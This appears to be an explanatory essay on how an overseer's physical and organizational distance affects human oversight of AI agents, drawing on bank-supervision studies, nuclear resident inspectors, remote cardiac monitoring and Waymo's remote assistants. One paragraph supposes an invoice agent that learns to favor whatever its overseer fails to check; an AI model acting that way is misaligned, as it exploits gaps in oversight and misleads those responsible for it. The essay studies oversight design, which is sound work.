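# How an Overseer's Physical and Organizational Distance Affects AI Oversight

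## What it means to oversee from a distance

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when their judgment, a set criterion or the law calls for it. The definition doesn't specify where those people work or who employs them, and it is not obvious whether either affects how well they oversee the system.

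A group of twelve hospitals might use 60 AI agents, five per hospital, to process supplier invoices. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal through many steps, with little step-by-step instruction. Each agent would open an invoice, match it with the purchase order and the delivery record, and release the payment. The group could have a clerk in each hospital watch the five agents there, hire a contractor abroad whose staff would watch all 60 on screens, or set up a central desk of five people at head office, each watching twelve agents.

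Nobody in these arrangements could approve every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such approval as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and recommends human decisions at chosen points, live monitoring and review in batches. So the clerk, the contractor and the desk would all work from alerts, samples and checkpoints, but they would differ in what they could understand from them.

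### Physical and organizational distance

Physical distance is how far the overseer is from where the work happens and where it has its effects. The invoice agents run on servers that could be anywhere, so the relevant distance is from the overseer to the hospital, specifically to the loading dock where the goods arrive and the ward that runs short if an unpaid supplier stops delivering.

Organizational distance is how much the overseer's employer, reporting line and incentives differ from those of whoever does the work. A clerk is organizationally close to the agents if the clerk reports to the finance director who bought them. An auditor from the health ministry is organizationally distant, even when sitting at the next desk.

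The two vary independently, and every combination exists or easily could.

| | Organizationally close | Organizationally distant |
|---|---|---|
| **Physically close** | An employee on site, such as the hospital's own clerk | A government inspector stationed on site, as at US nuclear plants |
| **Physically distant** | A company's own offshore staff, such as hospital group employees in a service center abroad | An outside evaluator working remotely, such as an audit firm that studies the payment logs from its own office |

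The on-site inspector is the least familiar of these. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants since the 1970s. According to a 2022 NRC backgrounder, each plant has at least two. They visit control rooms, read logbooks, watch repairs and hear safety concerns from plant employees, and they typically live in the surrounding community. To keep that closeness from turning into loyalty, the agency discourages inspectors from joining social activities that involve plant employees, requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff, and limits how long they may spend at one plant. The limit is seven years in the 2022 backgrounder and ten in a later notice on USAJOBS, the federal job site. These rules make sense only if an inspector can be near a plant and still independent of it, but tends to lose that independence over time.

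An overseer outside a company can still have extensive access to its information, though the company may control what the overseer publishes. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive non-public data. It also kept the right to redact what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used that right on most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

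Both distances are matters of degree, and who employs an overseer is only a rough guide to the overseer's incentives. If the contractor abroad could lose its contract for holding up too many payments, its interests may be closer than the clerk's to those of the managers who want the agents to run smoothly, even though the contractor seems distant from the hospital group both physically and organizationally.

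### Embedded, remote and centralized oversight

Embedded oversight is done by someone who works alongside the team or at the site where the work happens, like the hospital clerk. Remote oversight is done from somewhere else, through screens, sensors, logs or calls. Centralized oversight means one team covers many sites or systems. It is usually remote too, but the term describes how much the team covers, not where it sits. If the desk of five sat in one of the twelve hospitals, it would still be centralized, but it would be remote from only the other eleven. Each person on a centralized team can cover many systems. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 people on duty at any time to assist a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, or roughly 43 vehicles each.

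One organization can use several arrangements at once. In March 2026 the NRC voted for a leaner inspection program that in effect sorts tasks by how much they require inspectors to be on site. The program keeps two resident inspectors at each operating plant. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* states that inspectors will work remotely where document reviews and staff interviews are sufficient.

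Timing is easy to confuse with distance, but the two are separate. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) draws on a taxonomy that distinguishes synchronous oversight, in which a person watches live and can step in at once, from asynchronous oversight, in which a person reviews logs afterwards. There is also anticipatory oversight, in which people set limits on what the system may do before it runs. A distant contractor with a live feed may be in time to stop a transfer that an on-site clerk would find only the next morning, when checking the previous day's payments.

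### From noticing a problem to stopping it

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers are effective only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation and the remedies, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues instead distinguish the preconditions for monitoring from those for intervening. Both accounts fit a sequence of four steps: noticing a problem, understanding it, caring enough to act, and acting effectively.

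To notice trouble, an overseer must receive a sign of it and pick up on that sign. Gaube and colleagues treat these as separate preconditions, since a sign can be missing, late or scattered across several systems, and a person can overlook one in plain view. Noticing also depends on attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful to watch that a normal person's mind wanders.

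Understanding means working out what the sign indicates, how serious it is and which remedy would help. Experience in the field and feedback on how earlier cases turned out both help with this.

Caring enough to act involves motivation and a sense of responsibility. An overseer may know that a payment is wrong and still let it through because the form for blocking it is long, a bonus depends on speed, or the loss will fall on people the overseer never meets.

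To act effectively, an overseer needs intervention authority, which is the recognized power to change or stop the work without first asking those who do it, and a remedy that still works when the overseer uses it. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who can only observe cannot stop a risk from coming true. They also warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Faas and colleagues similarly describe a person who approves every payment out of habit as a gate in the process that provides no oversight.

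Since every step has to succeed, the weakest one matters most. Suppose, for simplicity, that the four steps are independent and an overseer gets each right 90 percent of the time. The overseer then stops 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of the problems. A central desk with better software might notice 99 percent of them but act effectively only half the time, because each hospital must agree before a payment stops. With the other two steps unchanged, the desk would stop only about 40 percent of the problems, but a study that measured only how many it noticed would record an improvement.

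### Situation awareness and one wrong payment

Situation awareness is a standard model of noticing and understanding, drawn from research on pilots and other operators. The engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1988 as having three levels: perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts this definition and calls situation awareness critical for overseeing AI systems. It also cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, in various domains, where situation awareness predicted performance.

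Suppose an invoice agent has queued a €48,000 payment to a supplier of surgical gloves. The gloves arrived and the amount is right. But last week a fraudster posing as the supplier emailed the hospital new bank details, and the agent accepted them.

At the level of perception, the overseer sees that the account number differs from the one on earlier invoices. If the screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount, awareness fails at this level, however clever the overseer is.

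Comprehension means connecting the new account number with the emailed request and the fact that nobody phoned the supplier to confirm it. Together, these details probably indicate fraud. But suppliers do change banks, and an overseer who sees a dozen such changes a week may well assume this one is routine.

Projection means anticipating what will happen next. The agent has stored the new account, so it will pay the supplier's next invoices there too, and the real supplier, still unpaid, may hold back the next delivery of gloves. An overseer who anticipates this blocks the account and warns the purchasing office, while one who stops at comprehension may cancel only a single payment.

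The model fits distant overseers imperfectly. In *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (2021), Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues observe that Endsley described someone on the spot who builds up awareness continuously, whereas a remote operator often starts with no knowledge of the scene, though perhaps with sensor data that nobody on the spot has. People may also not move through the model's levels in order. For *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), the same team had ten people watch eight driving videos and describe what was happening and what could happen next. The participants mixed comprehension and prediction freely. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to use the levels as a list of what awareness contains, without assuming that people acquire it in that order.

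### Why comparisons mislead

Suppose the hospital group replaces its clerks with the contractor, and the share of wrong payments caught before the money leaves drops from 80 to 60 percent. Distance could explain the drop, but so could any of four other changes. The clerks could ask the storeroom whether a delivery had come, while the contractor's staff see only the log. Each contractor employee watches 20 agents instead of five, which may exceed the fan-out, the number of systems one person can supervise before some must wait for attention. The contractor can only send the hospital a warning, whereas the clerks could freeze a payment. The contractor also earns a fee for each case it closes.

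This is confounding, in which several possible causes change together, so a comparison cannot show which of them produced the result. It can make distance look better than it is as easily as worse. If the central desk catches more errors than the clerks did, the cause may be the new software that came with the desk.

Two sites that both report "a human in the loop" may practice very different kinds of oversight. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person who approves a plan, one who monitors a stream of actions and one who inspects the finished product see different information and face different delays and workloads. The person who approves the plan, for example, cannot catch an error in the details of a single command.

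Real arrangements also combine several differences. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo's assistants in the Philippines face a longer signal delay than those in the United States (250 milliseconds against 150) and need a local driver's license, not an American one. Only a US-based team may move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). If the two groups had different safety records, location would be one of several possible explanations.

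One of these components, the power to decide, has been studied separately. *Don't blame me* (2026) compared participants who had a meaningful choice while overseeing a drone with others who did not. Those without a choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. The power to decide can therefore alter how responsible an overseer feels. An organization that moves its overseers away and removes their authority at the same time could easily attribute the resulting indifference to the move rather than to the loss of authority.

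People can also feel remote from those they serve without being far away. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who spent three months reviewing chats between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors disliked the lack of connection with the students and doubted that their corrections mattered, yet they also taught the course's weekly tutorials. They saw the chats without names, and their feedback was added to the assistant only once during the study. The study covered only eight tutors on one course, so the finding may not generalize widely, but here the design of the task seems to explain the tutors' remoteness better than physical distance does.

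A clean test of distance would move a clerk to a building 500 miles away and keep the screen, agents, powers and employer the same. Organizations have little reason to run this test, since they usually move oversight to change its cost, workload or independence. The lack of a test may not matter much to a hospital group that only has to choose a supplier, because it can compare whole packages and take the one that catches the most errors. It matters a good deal once that package starts to fail, because the group then has to know whether to bring the overseers back or give them better screens and the power to freeze a payment.

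There are three competing explanations for the differences. The first is that closeness itself helps, because people near the work learn things that logs don't contain and feel answerable to the people it affects. The second is that remote and centralized overseers do as well or better, because they can compare many sites, specialize and keep their independence. The third is that the differences come from other factors that vary with distance, such as information, workload, authority and incentives, and that distance would matter little if those were equal.

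## The case for overseers who are close to the work

The clerk in the hospital can walk to the loading dock and ask whether the gloves arrived. People who favor close oversight think much of what an overseer needs to know is similarly easy to learn on the spot and hard to learn any other way. They call it soft information, knowledge that comes from contact and observation and is hard to put in a report or a number. An examiner who visits a bank can see whether its managers answer questions directly and whether anyone is still building the shopping center that secures its largest loan.

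Bank supervisors have argued that local offices give them better information. *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2024) quotes the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which said in 2017 that its branches produce "a depth and breadth of information not possible from hundreds of miles away." The paper also cites the instruction in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examination manual to judge a bank's loans in light of local and regional conditions. An examiner unaware of a drought, for example, may mistake a jump in late farm loans for a sign of careless lending. US law partly reflects this view, requiring a full on-site examination of every insured bank every 12 or 18 months, according to American Banker's *FDIC review of virtual exams sparks debate on bank supervision's future*.

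Defenders of closeness also argue that people behave better when their overseer can easily drop in and tell them face to face what is expected. They add that sharing the consequences of failure gives a nearby overseer a motive to prevent it. For example, a serious leak at a US nuclear plant would threaten the resident inspectors' own homes.

Researchers in fields well beyond banking and nuclear power also make the argument about information. Lim and colleagues draw on studies of venture capitalists who oversee start-ups, analysts who follow companies, and the US securities regulator, in which researchers treat distance as making information harder to collect. But banking has the best causal evidence, because US agencies have repeatedly closed local offices for reasons that had little to do with the banks nearby.

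### How an office closure tests the effect of distance

Three federal agencies divide the supervision of US commercial banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that are members of the Federal Reserve System, and the FDIC supervises those that are not. Two banks on the same street can therefore have different supervisors who work from different cities. If the OCC closes its local office, the national bank's examiners have to travel farther, but the state bank's examiners do not.

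Economists use this in a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose both banks lend out 60 percent of their assets before the closure. Two years later, the national bank lends out 70 percent and the state bank 63 percent. The state bank's rise of 3 points shows roughly what the local economy would have done to either bank. Subtracting it from the national bank's 10 points leaves 7 points as the estimated effect of the closure:

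Effect = (change at affected banks) − (change at comparison banks)

The subtraction works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the closure. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. Lim and colleagues compared the two groups' growth on 20 measures in each of the eight quarters before the closure. The groups differed at the 5 percent significance level in 7 of these 160 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 8 such differences.

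Lim and colleagues found no sign that agencies closed offices where banks were already in trouble, which could have explained both the closures and the later losses. The risk, profits and size of the banks under an office did not predict its closure. The agencies seem to have been consolidating, since offices next to a regional main office were more likely to close, and there is some evidence that closures followed when the main office's own workload grew more slowly.

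Closing an office is about as near as real organizations come to changing only an examiner's distance from the work. The rules, the employer and the examiners' legal powers stay the same, but the agency may assign new examiners instead of transferring the old ones, and the office that takes over may be busier than the one that closed.

### What banks did when their supervisors moved away

Lim and colleagues identified 11 permanent office closures in data covering 2002 to 2013: five by the FDIC, five by the OCC and one by the Federal Reserve. They compared 278 affected banks with 140 others in the same counties, from two years before each closure to two years after. All the banks had less than $1 billion in assets. Banks of this size have traveling examiners, who spend about half their time on the road, and no examiners stationed inside the bank.

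| Outcome | Affected banks relative to comparison banks |
|---|---|
| Total loans, as a share of assets | Up 6 to 10 percentage points |
| Commercial real estate loans, as a share of assets | Up 6 to 9 percentage points |
| Loans to individuals, as a share of assets | Down 5 to 6 percentage points |
| Z-score (how far profits can fall before the bank is insolvent) | Down by 19 to 32 percent of the average |
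| Bad loans during the 2008–09 crisis | 17 percent higher |
| Loans written off during the crisis | 38 percent higher |
| Probability of failing during the crisis | About 5 percentage points higher |

The paper describes the first result as a 6 to 10 percent rise in lending. Since the average bank lent out 61 percent of its assets, the change is large on either description. It was also a shift toward riskier lending, as regulators consider commercial real estate loans particularly risky. The timing fits too, since affected banks behaved no differently in the year before a closure, changed in the year it happened, and stayed changed for the next two.

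More lending is not bad in itself, and the old supervisors might have been too strict. The crisis results are the main evidence that the old supervisors were not too strict, but they are also the least reliable figures in the table, because they rest on six closed offices, four of which were FDIC offices that shut in the same year, and only 11 banks in the whole sample failed in 2008 and 2009.

Lim and colleagues compared banks by how much farther away their supervisors had moved, to check that distance was responsible rather than the disruption of a handover. The fifth of affected banks with the largest proportional increases in distance expanded their lending, while the fifth with the smallest increases did not, although they had also been through a handover. This is good evidence that distance affects lending. However, the link between distance and overall risk, measured by Z-score, is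 no longer statistically significant after controlling for other changes in each county and supervisory office.

The most informative result is that after a closure, loan loss provisions, the money a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad, became worse predictors of loans that would go bad in the next quarter. They still tracked loans that had already gone bad about as well as before. A supervisor anywhere can see in a bank's filings that a loan is already 90 days late, but a loan that is about to fail may not appear there at all. In Endsley's terms, the supervisors seem to have kept their perception but lost some of their ability to project what would happen next.

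Before the closures, the affected banks were on average 96 kilometers from their supervisor's office, perhaps an hour's drive. The study therefore compares examiners who could visit fairly easily with examiners for whom each visit took more of the day, rather than an overseer at the next desk with one on another continent. Lim and colleagues could not observe which office supervised which bank, so they assumed it was the nearest one of the right agency. The results held up when they looked only at the banks for which that assumption was most likely to be wrong.

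### A longer record from one agency

Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied only the OCC but over a much longer period. They similarly found that after a field office closed, the banks it had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their capital, lent more and became more likely to fail than comparable banks at the same time and place.

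CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* gives detailed figures for a 2017 version of the work, which traced offices from 1984 to 2014 through the OCC's old internal telephone directories. After an office closed, the affected banks' ratio of core capital to assets fell by 3.7 percent relative to unaffected banks in the same metropolitan area, so a ratio of 10 percent would fall to about 9.6 percent. Capital absorbs losses. It shrank because the banks paid it out to shareholders, with dividends 10 percent higher than at unaffected banks, and not because they lost money. Failures rose two to three years after the closure.

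The slides for the same version of *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2017) add two checks that Lim and colleagues could not make or did not report. When the OCC opened an office, nearby banks moved in the opposite direction from banks near closed offices, by a similar amount. When it closed an office, state-chartered banks in the same place, which the OCC doesn't supervise, showed no effect. A local boom or slump is unlikely to have produced both patterns.

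Their evidence that driving time was the cause is weaker. They report that the effect was larger where the driving time between a bank and its supervisor increased more. In the 2017 slides, however, this relationship is not statistically significant when all banks are taken together. It reaches the usual 5 percent threshold only in one size group, which supplies less than 7 percent of the observations.

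A capital ratio is hard information that OCC headquarters can read in a bank's quarterly filings, so it is not obvious what distant supervisors failed to see. Gopalan and colleagues answer that the filings don't fully show how risky a bank's loans are, and that local supervisors often make a bank hold more capital than the legal minimum. On this account, a distant supervisor can see the ratio but has a weaker basis for insisting that it is too low for that particular bank. Closeness would then help supervisors understand and act on a problem at least as much as it helps them notice it.

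The two studies support each other less than they seem to, because they share some of the same OCC closures and disagree about capital. Lim and colleagues found no clear change in capital relative to risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily, whereas Gopalan and colleagues found a fall of nearly 5 percent on a similar measure. Differences in samples, periods and agencies may explain the disagreement. Both studies do find that banks took more risk after their supervisors moved away, and the case for closeness depends on that finding.

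### What examiners learn by being there

The closure studies infer from banks' behavior that supervisors had lost information. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, looked for that information directly in Federal Reserve examiners' confidential ratings. Their data cover 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. Examiners rate each company from 1 (strong) to 5 (unsatisfactory).

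The researchers first predicted each rating from the company's financial reports, its previous rating and, if it was publicly traded, its share price. These data explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings. They then measured how far the examiner's rating departed from the prediction. If examiners learn things that aren't in the public data, the ratings of those better placed to learn them should depart from the prediction more often.

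Examiners do depart from the predicted ratings, though not by much. The average departure was 0.219 of a grade. Because the ratings and the rounded predictions are both whole numbers, that means roughly 22 one-grade departures in every 100 examinations. There were about three fewer when the examiner's office was more than 50 miles from the bank rather than less than 25. There were also about three fewer when the examination was done off-site, mostly at privately held banks, which have little public information for examiners to fall back on. When the examiner was both distant and off-site, there were about a third fewer departures.

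Beyhaghi and colleagues ran a demanding test that compared different examiners of the same bank. The result for distance held, but the result for off-site work weakened. They suggest that too few banks switched between on-site and off-site examination to measure the effect of off-site work well. That is plausible, but the evidence that distance matters is still stronger than the evidence that visiting the bank does.

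A rating that departs from the one predicted by public data is not necessarily more accurate. This measure counts the departure as information even when an examiner is going easy on a friend's bank. The banks' later performance only partly shows whether the ratings were right. After an unexpectedly tough rating, banks shrank and built up capital, which shows that they took the rating seriously but not that it was correct. After an unexpectedly lenient one, bad loans rose by 0.1 percentage points, against an average of 1.3 percent. That rise would be surprising if lenient ratings mostly reflected good news that only the examiner knew. The researchers think leniency allowed risks to build up, though some of the leniency may also have been error or friendliness.

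The prediction uses the bank's previous rating, which an earlier examiner produced, quite possibly on a visit. So the 70 to 80 percent is not the share of an examiner's work that a computer could do from public data either.

### When every examination went remote

In March 2020 the pandemic stopped most visits by bank examiners, whether they were based nearby or far away. In the doctoral dissertation *The Effect of Off-Site Examination*, Shin (2022) used this to study what the visits had contributed, comparing banks far from their supervisor's field office with banks near one. Presumably an examiner based nearby still knows the local economy when visits stop, while a distant examiner loses the main chance to learn anything that isn't in the files.

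The distant banks moved into riskier assets and prepared less conservatively for loan losses. Those that made their loan portfolios riskier were also less profitable, especially if they started with little capital. This resembles what happened after the office closures, although here no office had moved.

However, other things changed in 2020 besides where examiners worked. According to the Boston Fed's *Ensuring 'safety and soundness' amid COVID-19* (2022), examiners did less examining and more outreach and off-site monitoring, partly to let banks concentrate on helping customers. Community Banking Connections' *Conducting Offsite Bank Examinations* describes the same shift across the Federal Reserve. Comparing near banks with distant ones removes only the effects that both groups shared. Distant banks may therefore have been responding to lighter supervision of any kind, or they may have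 had different customers, whom the pandemic affected differently.

Supervisors did not conclude from the experience that remote work had failed. The Minneapolis Fed's *Bank examinations during COVID-19* reports both benefits and challenges in working entirely off-site. In Bloomberg Law's *Bank Exams Will Regain Human Touch When Pandemic Recedes*, Todd Phillips of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, pointed out that much of an examination is reviewing documents, which examiners can do anywhere. This is compatible with Shin's result, because a remote examiner could do most of the job as well as an on-site one and still miss an important loan.

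Remote supervision can be useful even if closeness has advantages. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, a study of off-site surveillance by bank supervisors, found that reducing this surveillance lowered the value of the affected banks, especially those whose cash flows were hardest for outsiders to read. So opaque banks seem to benefit most from both close and remote supervision.

### When the supervisors quit

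The relocation of a regional Federal Home Loan Bank in 1983 is evidence about staffing, though people sometimes cite it as evidence about distance. At the time, these regional banks supervised savings and loan associations, which mostly made home loans. In September 1983, the bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas.

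*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned instead of moving. Most of the rest were clerical staff, and two field agents remained to cover nearly 500 institutions. The examiners, who had a different employer, did not leave in such numbers, but examinations also fell sharply and did not recover until 1986.

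The institutions under this depleted office raised their risky real estate investments by about 3.5 to 5 percent of assets, compared with institutions in other districts under the same rules. In early 1986, other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examination, and the extra risk-taking stopped growing. The affected institutions became more likely to fail, and their failures cost the government's insurance fund more. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), also reports that the institutions grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital.

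The move was meant to bring supervisors closer. Dallas was one of the largest metropolitan areas in the district and had a major airport, so officials expected visits to become easier. The office was now very close to institutions in and around Dallas, but almost nobody worked there. Although the episode is strong evidence that supervision restrains risk, it is not evidence that distance weakens supervision.

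It also raises a doubt about the later closures, since some examiners may have quit then too. Small increases in distance had no effect on lending, and both teams took care to compare banks under the same office, which share its staff. Both facts weaken the doubt, but neither team reports how many examiners left.

### Does closeness lead to capture?

Capture is an overseer's drift toward serving the interests of those overseen. If capture were the main effect of closeness, the closures should have made banks safer by replacing a friendly local supervisor with a stranger. Lim and colleagues designed their study to test this prediction against the soft-information one.

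The worry is serious, and supervisors share it. In a 2013 review that Lim and colleagues quote, the OCC warned that examiners who stay at one institution for years may "get stale and become too familiar" with its managers. The agency has since shortened placements and reduced the number of examiners on site, according to *Examining from Home*. The article, written while examiners were working remotely, suggests that distance might make them more objective and more willing to have uncomfortable conversations.

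In both closure studies, banks took more risk after the supervisor moved away, so on average the loss of information outweighed any gain in independence. Capture may still have been present, since the studies measure only the sum of the two effects, and one result in the 2017 slides is a possible sign of it. Banks with longer relationships with the closed office reacted less to losing it, though they should have reacted more if soft information builds up over the years. One possible explanation is that long-standing supervisors had already become lenient, so these banks had less to gain when the office closed. Gopalan and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and treat the result only as evidence against the idea that lost relationships explain their findings.

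The comparison also made it easy for closeness to look good, because the banks that Lim and colleagues studied had visiting examiners, who returned to their own office and colleagues between examinations. The OCC's warning was about examiners who spend years inside one large bank. The studies show that being an hour's drive from a bank is better than being farther away, but they don't show that being based permanently inside the bank is better still.

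Capture also complicates the claim that overseers do better when they share the consequences. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research in which state regulators were more lenient than federal ones toward the same banks, partly because they worried more about the local economy. A supervisor whose neighbors work for a bank's borrowers shares both the immediate harm of cutting off credit and the eventual harm of a bank failure, and the immediate harm may well influence the supervisor more. Of the four arguments for closeness, this one has the least support from banking.

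The result also does not extend to every bank. When the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the largest banks in the euro area, those banks reduced their lending, whereas distance from supervisors had the opposite effect on small American banks. Lim and colleagues suggest that local knowledge matters less for a large international bank.

### What carries over to AI agents

The closures left supervisors less well informed and also gave bankers a reason to behave differently. A bank's managers know when their supervisor has moved, and its shareholders profit if extra risk pays off. But an invoice agent may have no information about who is watching it or from where, and nothing to gain from a wrong payment.

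This could make a large difference to how much harm distance does. Suppose the hospital group's agents queue 100 wrong payments a month. A clerk who catches 80 percent lets 20 through, and a contractor who catches 60 percent lets 40 through. If the agents behave the same under either, distance adds 20 wrong payments a month. If the weaker check also caused the agents to queue 150 wrong payments, the contractor would let 60 through, and distance would add 40. The banking studies measure something like the second case, so they probably overstate the harm distance would do with an agent that doesn't respond to its overseer.

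But other people can respond even if the agent does not. A fraudster who learns that nobody phones suppliers any more will send more emails with new bank details. A finance director under pressure to pay faster may loosen the agents' settings once the clerk isn't there to object. An agent that keeps learning from which payments go through could also come to favor whatever its overseer fails to check, without anyone intending it.

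The argument from soft information applies more directly to AI, but only to the extent that the log lacks the relevant facts. A log can record every step an agent took, which is far more than a bank's filings reveal about how its managers decide on a loan. But the log may show that a delivery was complete when the storeroom staff know that half the boxes were empty. Better technology will not necessarily close this gap. Gopalan and colleagues found that the effect of office closures stayed about the same over three decades, even though computers and communications improved enormously.

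The hospital group can find out how much this matters before it moves anyone. For a few months, its clerks could record each payment they stopped and whether the reason was in the log. If nearly all the reasons were there, the contractor abroad could in principle have stopped the same payments. If many came from a phone call or a walk to the storeroom, the group would need to keep somebody nearby or pay for another way to get the same facts.

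## The case for remote and centralized overseers

The hospital group may have better reasons than cost to move oversight away from its sites. People who favor remote or centralized oversight make five arguments for it. A few experts can cover many sites, and a person out of danger can judge calmly. A central team can see patterns that no single site shows, and it can apply one standard everywhere. People far from the work are also more likely to stay independent of those they oversee. An arrangement may have only some of these advantages. For example, a contractor abroad who watches a single hospital might be calm and independent but could not compare that hospital with any other.

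### Sharing scarce experts

Advocates of remote intensive care argue that there are too few specialist doctors to put one in every unit at every hour, so one team should watch several units by video. Ordinary wards are more often short of attention. A heart patient there may wear a small transmitter that sends the heart's electrical signal to a screen, which is called telemetry. *What Happened on Telemetry?* (Sandau and Funk, 2019) explains that at some hospitals nobody has the sole job of watching that screen, and nurses check it between other tasks. Many alarms are false or unimportant, and staff who hear too many become slow to react.

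The Cleveland Clinic responded by moving patient monitoring off-site. The cardiologist Daniel Cantillon, who directs its central monitoring unit, argued that activity at a nursing station distracts the people there, while a separate team can give its full attention to monitoring. He and his colleagues published the results in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016. According to Healio's *Off-site central monitoring applying standardized cardiac telemetry safe, effective* (2016), the unit covered 99,048 patients who were not critically ill over 13 months, about 72,000 at the main campus and the rest at three regional hospitals. Lincoln Daily News reported that each technician watched up to 48 patients at a time.

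Ward staff called an emergency team to monitored patients 3,243 times. In 979 of these cases, the patient's heart rhythm or rate had changed detectably within the previous hour. The technicians noticed the change and properly notified the hospital in 772 of the 979 cases (79 percent), and missed it in 176. In 16 others the alarm and the emergency call came at the same moment, and in 15 the notification process failed. The unit gave advance warning in only about 24 percent of all 3,243 emergencies, mainly because most had no detectable change in the hour before.

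Nobody measured how many of the same 979 changes a nurse or technician on the ward would have caught, so the 79 percent can't be compared with on-site monitoring. Cardiac arrests barely changed after the unit opened, from 126 to 122, but with counts this small, the comparison could have missed a rise or fall of a fifth in the true rate. The clinic also tightened its criteria for monitoring at the same time, which cut the number of monitored patients from 670 to 580. Monitoring fewer low-risk patients reduces pointless alarms wherever the technicians sit. Cantillon and colleagues acknowledged that an observational study could not show cause, and Sumeet Chugh, a heart rhythm specialist at another hospital, told Reuters that proof would require randomly assigning patients to on-site or off-site monitoring.

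In the most encouraging result, the technicians anticipated cardiac arrest in 27 patients and called the emergency team directly, and 25 of those patients regained circulation. This result also lacks a comparison group, but it shows that a distant technician can be useful when they can directly contact someone who can help.

That route can fail even inside one building. Sandau and Funk discuss a 78-year-old woman whose monitor was watched by a technician in another part of the same hospital. When he saw her heart slowing, he phoned the ward, which put him on hold because her nurse was busy with another patient. He watched her heart stop, called again and got no answer, and wondered whether staff were already treating her or whether the reading was wrong. She died. He had noticed the problem in time, but he could neither check what it meant nor do anything about it. The Cleveland unit had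 prepared for this kind of failure with an updated list of which nurse had which patient, direct mobile numbers and a separate crisis phone.

A central team also creates work for staff at the bedside. *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring* reports that about 42 percent of the Cleveland unit's notifications concerned technical problems such as a failed lead or a lost signal. The unit sent more than 410,000 notifications in total, so bedside staff had over 400 of these problems a day to deal with. Each expert can also watch only so many patients. Sandau and Funk cite a randomized trial in which people responsible for more than 40 patients were significantly slower to identify dangerous rhythms, and Cleveland's limit was 48.

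Waymo has defended a similar arrangement to Congress, telling Senator Markey that its cars usually receive remote advice within seconds of requesting it, from centers in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Star. The extra tenth of a second that a signal takes to reach the Philippines matters little compared with a wait of seconds. The delay is acceptable because the car keeps driving itself, and Waymo's defense would be weaker if the remote assistants had to brake.

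### Judging calmly from out of danger

A soldier who may die while deciding whether someone is a threat has a strong reason to shoot first. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that an armed robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is surer of its target. It also need not feel fear or anger, or force new information to fit its expectations. Arkin notes that this last tendency may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

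Arkin's evidence that danger harms judgment includes a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, published in 2006. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants, and those with high levels of anger or combat exposure were nearly twice as likely to do so as those with low levels. The survey supports his premise, but it cannot show that moving people away would help, because it compared only troops who were in the war zone. Arkin does not claim that it would. He proposes using robots, and he warns in the same paper that drone operators in Nevada may feel no regret because they are so far from the people they kill.

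In "Moral Predators", the philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that commanders have a duty to use drones in any justified operation where drones can do the job. *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) explains the principle behind this argument. Someone who orders another person to do something good must not expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the good in a way that safer means cannot. A drone removes the risk to the pilot, so the commander should use one.

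However, Strawser adds the condition that the protection must not "interfere with the agent's ability to act justly." If distance makes pilots worse at telling a fighter from a farmer, the duty no longer holds. The principle therefore applies only if remote pilots judge at least as well as pilots on the scene, so it cannot be evidence that they do.

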